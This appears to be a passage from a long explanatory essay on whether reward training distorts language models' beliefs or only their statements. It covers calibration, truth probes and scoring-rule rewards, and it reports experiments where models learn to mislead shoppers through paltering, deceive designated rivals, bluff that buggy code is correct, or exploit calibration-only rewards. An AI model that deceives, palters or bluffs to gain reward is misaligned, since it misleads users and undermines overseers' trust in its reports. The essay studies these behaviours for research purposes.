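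| Phones the assistant says have 5G | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.9 and 0.7 phones | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 phones | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The 0.9 and 0.1 phones | 0 | 1 |
| The 0.3 and 0.1 phones | −0.95 | 0.05 |

The last row describes a systematic liar. Its index is low because its claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do, so a reader also has to check the sign of r. The index is undefined for an assistant that says "yes" about every phone, since it never makes a "no" claim to compare.

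In the experiment, RLHF raised the index from 0.379 to 0.665. The strength of the correlation between belief and claim therefore fell from about 0.62 to about 0.34.

The weaker connection between claims and beliefs could in principle come from damaged beliefs, since claims would not correlate with beliefs that had become random. Comparing claims at the same level of belief gives better evidence. Liang and colleagues grouped the answers by the probability the model had given that a feature was present, then measured how often it asserted the feature in each group. After RLHF, the model made this assertion much more often, especially when it had given a low probability.

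If training had only raised the assistant's estimate for a phone from 0.3 to 0.9, the phone would have moved to a higher group, and the rate of "yes" claims among the phones still at 0.3 wouldn't have changed. A higher rate within the low groups therefore means that the assistant's claims followed its estimates less closely. The researchers conclude that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. However, they give no figure for how far the beliefs moved, and the rates within groups don't show how many products changed groups, so beliefs could also have shifted somewhat.

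The index also covers only explicit claims, and RLHF made models mislead in other ways. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant recommended the cheaper of the two vacuums that had one. Afterwards, it recommended a still cheaper vacuum whose filter type was missing from the table, calling it the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". The researchers call this paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. They estimated that each instance of paltering harmed customers' purchases nearly twice as much after RLHF as before.

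### How far to trust a multiple-choice answer

All of this depends on the multiple-choice question the researchers used to measure belief. It allowed only two answers, 1 for yes and 2 for no, whereas the question they used to classify the assistant's claims also allowed "uncertain".

The difference matters most when the entry is missing. An assistant that doesn't know whether a phone has 5G can tell the customer so, but it has to lean one way on the belief question. The resulting probability might reflect a reasonable guess based on the phone's price, or only a tendency to choose the first option. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

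The wording of a question can also matter. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version on reworded versions of the same questions. Wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat version's answers than in the pretrained model's. A single fixed question therefore measures belief less dependably after RLHF than before it, which makes it a problematic way to compare the two models.

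The multiple-choice answer also comes from the network that RLHF changed. The reward was based on conversations with customers, so training may have left multiple-choice answers alone only because that format never came up. Even so, if the model correctly answers "no" to the multiple-choice question after telling a customer "yes", it must still have had access to the information. An incorrect answer would be much harder to interpret, because the model could have lost the information, or its habit of saying "yes" could have spread to the multiple-choice format.

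Because the table is in the prompt, the model only has to read the entry to answer correctly that a phone lacks 5G. The experiment therefore tests whether a model trained to please customers can still read a fact in its prompt, but not whether reward changes what its weights encode about phones.

The index is even harder to interpret outside the shop scenario. For GPT-4o-mini, on a broader set of scenarios, the paper reports an index of 0.952 and a correlation of −0.48, but its own formula would give 0.52 for that correlation. The other values in the table are inconsistent in the same way, as if each correlation were printed ten times too large. The comparison before and after RLHF doesn't rely on these values.

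### Calibration before and after later training

Calibration offers another way to test beliefs, one that compares them with the facts instead of with the model's claims. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and likewise at every other level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual measure, expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bands by confidence and calculate

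error = sum over all bands of (share of predictions in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|).

Suppose the assistant makes 100 predictions about phones. It is 90% confident in 60 of them, and 42 of those (70%) are correct. It is 60% confident in the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report made the effect of later training on calibration widely known. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites it as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. GPT-4 is several generations old, but researchers have since found the same pattern in many other models.

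Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) made the broadest of these measurements in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked models open questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests, with models of up to 72 billion weights, pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. Models given further training were often overconfident.

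They also found that the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B were both better calibrated than a version further trained with DPO. This suggests that DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected replies, caused the worse calibration in that family. But according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), an earlier analysis identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes.

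Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of training optimizes. Suppose a pretrained model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% right. It could lower its loss by giving its top answers slightly less probability whenever it is 70% confident. If that correction is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction would lower its loss. The proof requires the loss to be a proper scoring rule, as the pretraining loss is, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training on reward.

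### Why overconfidence need not mean a damaged belief

A reward for correct answers makes a model overconfident even if its estimate of the facts never changes. Suppose the evidence gives a 0.7 probability that a phone has 5G. A pretrained model answers "yes" in 70% of samples and "no" in 30%, matching the evidence. It is then trained with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Its average reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it keeps mixing its answers, and 0.7 if it always says "yes". Training therefore pushes it towards saying "yes" every time. Its confidence, measured by how often it gives the same answer, rises to 100%, but its accuracy on such questions is only 70%.

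After this training, the mix of answers reflects a choice of action instead of the model's belief. The 0.7 may still be somewhere inside the network, but sampling answers no longer reveals it.

Measurements of RLVR fit this account. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, and tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition. Average confidence rose during training, and the calibration error grew moderately, from an already high 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning calibrated them much better.

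The second paper also explains why RLVR had so little chance of correcting the problem. It sampled many answers from the models before reinforcement learning and recorded the probability of the token that gave the final decision. That probability was already very high in nearly every sample. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and there were no suitably cautious samples to strengthen.

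Reasoning before answering can worsen a model's calibration even without training on reward. When Nakkiran and colleagues asked pretrained models to work through mathematics problems step by step, the models became underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but the share of samples that gave it was too low to reflect that accuracy. A developer who compares a pretrained model's direct answers with the answers a reasoning model gives after reasoning therefore can't separate the effect of reward from the effect of reasoning.

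Some calibrated information seems to survive later training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are better calibrated when they state their confidence in words than when researchers read it from token probabilities. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are also significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Because the answer is the same in both cases, at least part of the overconfidence comes from how the conversation presents the answer.

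Nobody has fully traced what inside the network makes pretrained and post-trained models differ in confidence. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which adjust how confident a model's output is without changing which token it ranks first. The two kinds of model had largely the same entropy neurons with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain the difference.

### A truth probe that reads the answer instead

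A probe does not use the model's output, but it can mislead in a different way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. Reward trains the model to tell allies the true value and rivals the other value.

| Person asking | Secret value | Answer that earns reward |
|---|---|---|
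| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe using only conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The secret value and the rewarded answer are always the same in those conversations, so the probe might learn to read either one, and testing it on more conversations with allies could not show which. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

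With rivals, the rewarded answer is usually not the true one. If the probe has learned to read the rewarded answer, it will label nearly every case backwards. A researcher seeing this might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, was trained with reward to give every rival the wrong value. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random case with the value 1 above a random case with the value 0, so guessing would score 0.5. At the last layer, a probe fitted only on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, while a probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

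The score of 0.006 is almost perfectly inverted. The rewarded answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe scores 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 as a detector of the rewarded answer.

Four other reward-trained models that deceived rivals almost every time gave similar results. In the models that Jayabahu examined layer by layer, the allies-only probe read the truth perfectly at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, nearer the output. The comparison between the two probes isn't quite fair, because the mixed probe's training set was about twice as large and included labelled examples of deception. The comparison shows that the secret value was still readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the truth from the answer.

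Refitting a probe for each new condition can also lead researchers to mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Probes refitted on allies for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while a single probe fitted once scored at least 0.875 on rivals for every wording. For one wording, both probes scored perfectly on allies, but the refitted one scored 0.080 on rivals and the fixed one 0.986.

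The same ambiguity affects the truthfulness direction that Du and colleagues found. They measured it just before the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE" in a task where the model was usually correct, so for most true statements it was about to say "TRUE". The direction they followed through later training may therefore represent the coming answer at least as much as the truth of the statement.

Other work has found that truth-related probes often transfer poorly to new settings after RLVR, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains those failures. A low probe score on deceptive answers isn't enough to show that a model no longer represents what is true. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) also gives positive evidence from a less artificial task, in which a probe fitted before reinforcement learning still separated true from false in models that had learned to bluff.

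### When the fact isn't in the prompt

The game's main limit is that the prompt states the secret value. The mixed probe may be reading a copy of that number that the network carried forward. If so, its perfect score is weak evidence that the model holds a belief. The shopping experiment has the same limit wherever the table contains the answer.

Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the value. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the value is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The value is therefore 0, but the prompt doesn't give it. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed probe did no better than chance through layer 16, then reached 1.000 in deeper layers. When the prompt gave the value directly, a probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the deeper layers held something the model had worked out.

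This extends the result to inferred facts, but only for a model that deceived because of its instructions. Three attempts to use reward to train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred value all failed. So the case that matters most for the shop, where a model reaches its own conclusion and then says the opposite because of reward training, remains untested in this game.

### Information the model has and information it uses

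A probe that reads the right fact doesn't show that the model uses it. The assistant's activations might contain a copy of the entry saying that a phone lacks 5G, while its reply depends only on which phone is cheapest. A probe would find the copy, but changing that copy would not change the reply.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The shopping experiment does this by changing entries in the table. Before RLHF, changing an entry from "lacks the feature" to "has the feature" raised Llama-3-8b's rate of positive claims by about 76 percentage points. After RLHF, the same change raised it by only 30 points, so the trained model still used the entry, but much less than before.

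Changing the activations gives less encouraging results. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations to test whether pushing them towards the truth would make the model honest. At most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful. A stronger push on a larger Qwen model made 57% of answers truthful when the secret value was 1. But because the push was always the same, it may only have made the model more likely to answer "1".

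In a model that deceived on instruction, steering with the allies-only probe's direction changed behaviour more than steering with the mixed probe's, even though the allies-only probe was worse at detecting truth. As the steering strength varied, the rate of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with the allies-only direction and from 37% to 52% with the mixed one, again counting only cases where the value was 1. This makes sense if the allies-only probe had found the model's planned answer, because changing the plan changes what the model says. It also weakens the steering evidence from Du and colleagues, whose truthfulness direction might flip "TRUE" and "FALSE" by changing the planned answer.

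To build a usable truth probe, the shop would need examples in which the assistant misled customers, labelled with the correct answer. The shop can get these from phones whose tables say they have no 5G, since the assistant sometimes tells customers that those phones have it. When the entry is blank, the table gives no correct answer to use as a label, so the shop would have to ask the manufacturer or test the phone.

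## Can reward be designed to favour accurate statements instead?

The main alternative to separation is to let reward affect the whole network, including its beliefs, and try to make the reward highest when the network's statements are accurate. For example, a shop that tests its phones, or asks the manufacturers about them, can use the answers to reward its assistant for being right, as well as to label a probe's training data.

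### Why a reward for correct answers encourages guessing

Suppose a phone's 5G entry is blank, and the assistant's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so guessing earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The reward is also the same whether the assistant expresses confidence or doubt in its guess.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q along with each answer, and trained it on

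reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared part is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the assistant's expected reward is 0.09 if it states a confidence of 0.3 and −0.4 if it states a confidence of 1. For any answer, the assistant maximises its expected reward by stating the true probability, p, that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct.

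The reward for correctness has to stay. If the assistant were trained only on −(q − c)², it could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, while an answer it honestly rated 30% likely to be correct would lose 0.21 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may exploit calibration-only rewards in this way. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score recreates the problem even if the reward for correctness is kept. The honest 30% answer then scores about −0.31 on average, while the deliberately wrong one still scores 0.

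*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared training on forecasting questions with the Brier score alone as the reward and with correctness added to it. The combined reward improved accuracy more, and Brier scores on validation questions were equally good. The model trained with the combined reward answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples and otherwise made low-confidence guesses on hard questions.

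### What the calibration term changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, on 20,000 questions whose answers depend on two paragraphs of text. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including mathematics and obscure facts.

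| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness had calibration errors of 37% and 46%. These match its error rates, as expected of a model that states near-total confidence in every answer. The calibration term removed most of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy on similar questions by about one percentage point.

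Most of the improvement came from the reward, although the model trained on both terms also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without that analysis, its calibration error was still 0.09. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model for the same analysis, its error on similar questions fell only to 0.34.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The trained model was also sometimes highly confident in answers that couldn't both be true, as if the assistant were 70% sure in one reply that a phone had 5G and 60% sure in another that it didn't.

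### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Questions about the future suit this kind of reward because their answers eventually become known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and on a larger set of generated questions. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions taught it the outcomes.

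The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. Lower is better in both columns, and always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

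The trained model beat o1 but not the market. It still made a return of about 10% in simulated trading, almost all of it on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%.

Later systems also learn to look for evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained an agent to search dated news and forecast the same event at several points before it resolved. On one benchmark, the agent's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for giving every outcome an equal probability. The researchers divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from stating a probability that its evidence doesn't support. Training narrowed both. A reward for accuracy can therefore improve both the evidence a system finds and how honestly it reports, whereas keeping reward from influencing beliefs only prevents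 reward from distorting them.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a similar agent, and its calibration improved by 30% to 40%. The agent scored 0.254 on 265 questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256. If these scores use the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, neither model did better than always answering 50%, so the questions must have been very hard.

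Supervised training on known outcomes can work better than training with a reward. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models with 8 billion weights to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. Supervised training on the outcomes reached 77.1% accuracy. Training with a right-or-wrong reward reached 71.35%, and only after the researchers had trained the model on examples of reasoning. Without that step, the model exploited the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. The comparison isn't exact, because the rewarded model also had to explain its choice.

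### How an algorithm can spoil a proper score

A proper scoring rule favours honest forecasts only if the training algorithm preserves its incentives. GRPO, the usual algorithm for RLVR, samples several replies to a prompt, subtracts the average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division distorts the scoring rule's incentives.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.3, and the model samples two forecasts, 0.25 and 0.35. If the event doesn't happen, the lower forecast scores better by 0.06. If it happens, the higher one scores better by 0.14. These differences cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14, so training doesn't push the forecast away from 0.3. Dividing the score differences by the standard deviation of the scores makes them the same size. The lower forecast then scores better 70% of the time and worse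 30% of the time, by the same margin, so training pushes the forecast down until it reaches zero.

In the 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, standard GRPO without other safeguards put 39.3% of forecasts within ten percentage points of 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division. Ye and colleagues proved that with more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. In their tests, the division worsened the Brier score but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

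The choice among proper scoring rules matters too. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same questions with five different rules, without the division. They left out the KL penalty so that only the scoring rule shaped the forecasts. All five trained models had better Brier scores than the original, but calibration error ranged from 0.043 under the logarithmic score to 0.095 under a rule that gives little weight to errors far from 0.5. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

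### When a checker can confirm only one answer

These rewards all need a known answer to every question. For many claims, a checker can confirm one answer but not its opposite. For example, running a program on test inputs can prove that it has a bug, but not that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov studied how reward affects honesty in such cases.

Their models judge whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" always earns b, because nobody can verify it. The answer "buggy" has to come with an input on which the function fails. It earns r if a checker confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. When the function has a bug, "correct" is a bluff that never fails to pay, while an honest attempt succeeds with some probability p and earns pr on average. To a first approximation, training therefore favours honesty when

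pr/b > 1.

Suppose b is 1 and a model finds a valid counterexample 66% of the time. An honest attempt then earns 0.924 on average if r is 1.4, which is less than the bluff earns, and 1.056 if r is 1.6, which is more. A small change in the reward should therefore reverse what the model learns.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in three settings.

| Setting | Answer that always earns b | Answer that earns r if it passes the check |
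|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | "The goal follows from the rules", with no valid proof | "It doesn't follow", with a list of everything that does |
| Python programs | "Correct" | "Buggy", with an input that makes the program fail |
| School mathematics | "I don't know" | A solution |

In mathematics, the guaranteed reward is for admitting ignorance, so the risk is that a model will claim not to know things it could work out. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three gives the same form as before, and answering has the higher expected reward when λ < p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of being correct. For a model that is right 70% of the time, a penalty above about 2.3 makes "I don't know" the better choice.

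Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with 20% or fewer honest answers, the researchers' threshold for collapsed honesty. One model had p = 0.66 on the logic puzzles. When r/b was 1.39 (pr/b ≈ 0.92), its three runs fell to between 4% and 15% honest answers and recovered only to between 20% and 47% by the end. When r/b was about 1.62 (pr/b ≈ 1.07), both runs stayed honest. The models had at most 3.8 billion weights, and many of the results rest on one or two runs.

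### The race, the dip and the ceiling

The simple rule treats p as fixed, but a checker rewards only valid attempts, so p rises as the model gets better at them. A run that starts below the threshold can recover if p rises far enough before bluffing replaces the honest attempts. On easier logic puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, the honest share fell in all four runs, then rose again to between 68% and 85%.

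To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. The lottery gave the model no incentive to improve its attempts. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs stayed honest or recovered, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

Runs just above the threshold have the opposite problem and become less honest before they improve. The training data also include programs that really are correct, and learning to say "correct" about those makes the model likelier to say it about buggy ones. The fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

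p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here κ measures the pull from the correct programs, and p̃ is the success rate on buggy programs for which the model still gives both answers. As the model settles on the right answer for correct programs, κ shrinks and honesty recovers. On the logic puzzles, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose again. On code at pr/b = 1.25, it fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training stopped, so a developer who checked early would have thought the reward had failed.

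In one run, the researchers removed the correct programs from the training data. The dip disappeared, but within 30 steps the model labelled every correct program buggy.

Rewarding honest answers much more heavily doesn't solve the problem either, because the push towards "buggy" also spreads to correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements before training that this effect would outweigh the opposing push when pr/b exceeded about 2.2. At a pr/b of 2, both code models judged correct programs about as well after training as before. At 3, they caught most of the bugs but called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. Each figure comes from a single run.

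They recommend starting with a large reward for checked answers and reducing it once the model's success rate has risen. The logic model's p rose from 0.66 to 0.77 after training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. It then stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs at an r/b of 1.39, the same ratio at which the original model had failed.

The shop could apply this to phones with a blank 5G entry. Suppose "yes" always earns b, and "no" earns r if the assistant links to a manufacturer's page confirming that the phone lacks 5G. If the assistant finds such a page half the time, r must be more than twice b for "no" to earn more on average. The shop should also check that the assistant hasn't started denying that other phones have 5G.

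### What a bluffing model still represents

On the easier logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether models that had learned to bluff still represented the truth. They fitted a linear probe to the model's activations before reinforcement learning and kept the probe unchanged afterwards, which avoids the problem Jayabahu found with refitting. In the ten models whose honesty had collapsed, they tested the probe on random pairs of goals, one that followed from the rules and one that didn't. The probe still gave the first a higher score in 92% to 99% of pairs.

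However, the scores had shifted. With its original cutoff, the probe classed between 55% and 98% of the goals that didn't follow as following, in line with what the models now said. A supervisor who relied on that cutoff would have concluded that the models had come to believe their bluffs, even though the scores still separated the two kinds of goal.

One possible explanation is that the probe's scores reflect both the truth and the planned answer. Because the models now gave nearly the same answer to everything, the planned answer would shift all the scores without erasing the difference between true and false cases. The researchers ran this test on only one kind of logic puzzle, so it doesn't show that bluffing models retain the truth about code or about facts stored in their weights.

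### How often leading models guess

Current models differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by an independent evaluation firm, includes a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

In autumn 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

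A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is useful. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, which adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. Plain accuracy always favours guessing, but the net score favours it only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model listed at the time, but its net score was only 46 because it got about 22 of every 100 questions wrong. That is roughly 70% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model with the same accuracy but Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% would have got about one in 100 wrong.

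These figures don't show why the models differ. A reward that ignored wrong answers could produce a high rate, but so could the examples used in supervised fine-tuning or the instructions a developer gives the model. The figures also don't show whether a model that guessed could have recognised that it didn't know the answer.

### Questions that accuracy rewards can't cover

A reward for accuracy needs a correct answer to compare the assistant's statement with. The 2026 comparison of scoring rules used events that resolved within 7 to 90 days and left out any that couldn't be settled unambiguously. The shop can check whether a phone has 5G, but it can't easily check whether a customer would have been happier with a different phone. If people judge statements that are hard to check, the reward depends on what they find convincing, and the assistant again gains by pleasing them.

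Withholding reward from unverified answers works only where a checker can confirm whichever answer is right. In the logic puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 90% honest. For code, a model would get no reward for recognising a correct program, because the checker could not confirm that the program was correct.

Forecasts that affect the events they predict cause a different problem. Training on resolved questions avoids it, because no forecast can change a recorded outcome. But *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on open questions and rewards them when the events resolve. If people act on forecasts made during this kind of training, a policy-gradient method such as GRPO would train the shop's sell-out predictor to announce 0.80 instead of 0.70. This would also violate Scientist AI's requirement of consequence invariance.

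Few products are trained for accuracy alone. Suppose the shop's assistant states a probability q that a phone has 5G, and its reward is the negative Brier score plus 0.2q, which the shop adds because customers like optimism. The expected reward is highest when q is 0.1 above the true probability, so the assistant says 0.4 when it should say 0.3. As with the one-weight battery estimate, the accuracy term limits the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

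Even when the reward depends only on accuracy, it is unclear whether training changes what a model believes or only what it reports. Damani and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the last layer of the model they had trained only on correctness. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 55% of the time, close to chance. The stated confidence of the model trained for calibration was higher for the right answer 69% of the time. Calibration training may therefore have taught the model to form a new estimate of its own reliability instead of reporting one it already had, although the probe could have missed an estimate encoded in another way or at another layer. Either change would make the assistant's statements more accurate on questions like those in its training, but the shop would still need to know which had happened when nobody can check the answer.

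## Can a separate predictor be put inside an agent without losing the benefit?

A shop with an accurate predictor still has to decide what to order, which offers to make and what to tell customers. In one well-understood case, engineers can design the predictor and the decision-making part independently and lose nothing. In most other cases the two interact, because actions affect what evidence the predictor receives, and a planner that searches through many options tends to pick ones the predictor overrates.

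### Where separation costs nothing

An agent that can't fully observe its surroundings can keep a belief state, a probability distribution over possible states of the world given everything the agent has observed and done. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes how the agent updates this distribution in two steps. The agent first predicts how its last action probably changed the state, then uses Bayes' rule to combine that prediction with the new observation.

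Suppose the shop has too many phones but doesn't know exactly how many. Let x be the surplus in hundreds, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The shop can change its next order by u, which makes the surplus x + u, and its cost is the square of whatever surplus or shortage remains. The expected cost is

(2 + u)² + 1.

The variance adds 1 whatever the shop does, so the best choice is u = −2, a cut of 200 phones. The best cut would be the same if the variance were 10. If staff count the stock and get 3, with an error variance of 1, a bell-shaped belief moves to a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. The best choice is then u = −2.5.

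Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, because the controller can treat its best estimate as the true state. It holds for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. Under the separation principle, the best controller for such a system combines a Kalman filter, which computes the belief state, with a feedback rule, which multiplies the estimated state by a fixed set of numbers. Engineers can design the filter without knowing the costs, and the feedback rule without knowing how noisy the observations are. This is the ideal case for a predictor trained only on accuracy, because information about the goal would not improve it.

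The ideal case is narrow. *Intrinsic Separation Principles* (2023) points out that the separation theorem doesn't apply to linear systems with limits on their states or actions. For example, if the shop's storeroom can hold only a fixed number of phones, the shop needs to know the probability of running out of space, which depends on the variance as well as the mean.

### When the planner needs the whole belief

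Uncertainty about what an action will do also breaks certainty equivalence. Suppose the shop now knows that its surplus is exactly 2, but its supplier follows order changes only loosely. A change of u alters the surplus by b × u, where b has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The expected cost is

(2 + u)² + 0.5u².

A cut of 200 phones would remove the surplus on average, but its expected cost is 2 because the supplier may overreact or underreact. The best choice is u = −1.33, which has an expected cost of 1.33. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule. When the change itself costs nothing and b has mean μ and variance σ², the best choice is

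u = −μx / (μ² + σ²).

A planner that receives only the mean of b can't apply this rule. The predictor can still be trained without reward, but it has to report its uncertainty accurately. If it were overconfident and gave b a variance of zero, the shop would cut 200 phones and its expected costs would be 50% higher.

### Actions that determine what the agent learns

The order also affects what the shop learns about its supplier. If other random changes in stock have a variance of 1, the variance of b after the next delivery is

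σ² / (1 + u²σ²).

Leaving the order unchanged keeps the variance at 0.5, because the delivery then contains no information about how the supplier reacts. The cautious cut of 133 phones reduces it to about 0.26, and a cut of 200 to about 0.17. A shop that will place many more orders might therefore accept a higher cost today to learn more about its supplier.

Too much caution can stop learning almost entirely. If the variance of b were 100, the rule would give u = −0.02, or two phones. So small a change would reduce the variance only to about 96, and the shop would be nearly as cautious next time. Klenske and Hennig call this the "turn-off phenomenon". A cut of 200 would have reduced the variance to about 0.25, but at an expected cost of 400.

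In 1960, the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum coined the term dual control for the problem of steering a system while probing it to learn how it works. The best solution can rarely be computed. Klenske and Hennig show that even for a system as simple as the shop's order, planning two steps ahead leads to expectations with no closed formula. Approximate methods can still produce sensible probing. In a simulation in *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), the controller did nothing for three steps because exploring wasn't worthwhile there. It then randomised its action for one step and quickly learned the unknown parameters.

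Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse connected dual control to the separation principle in the 1970s. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) describes their theorem, which covers linear systems with quadratic costs. Under the theorem, an agent can safely treat its estimate of the state as the truth, a property called certainty equivalence, exactly when its actions can't change how uncertain it will be about the state. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in half of the proof. Certainty equivalence can sometimes hold even when actions do affect the uncertainty, but it still holds whenever they can't.

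Corva gives an example of an action that changes how much an agent learns. The agent can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and its sensor's error variance at position x is 1 + x², so readings are noisier farther from 0. In both cases, the variance of the agent's belief is 2 before the next reading. A reading at position 0 reduces it to 0.67, while a reading at position 2 reduces it only to 1.43, so the agent gets about three times as much information if it stays.

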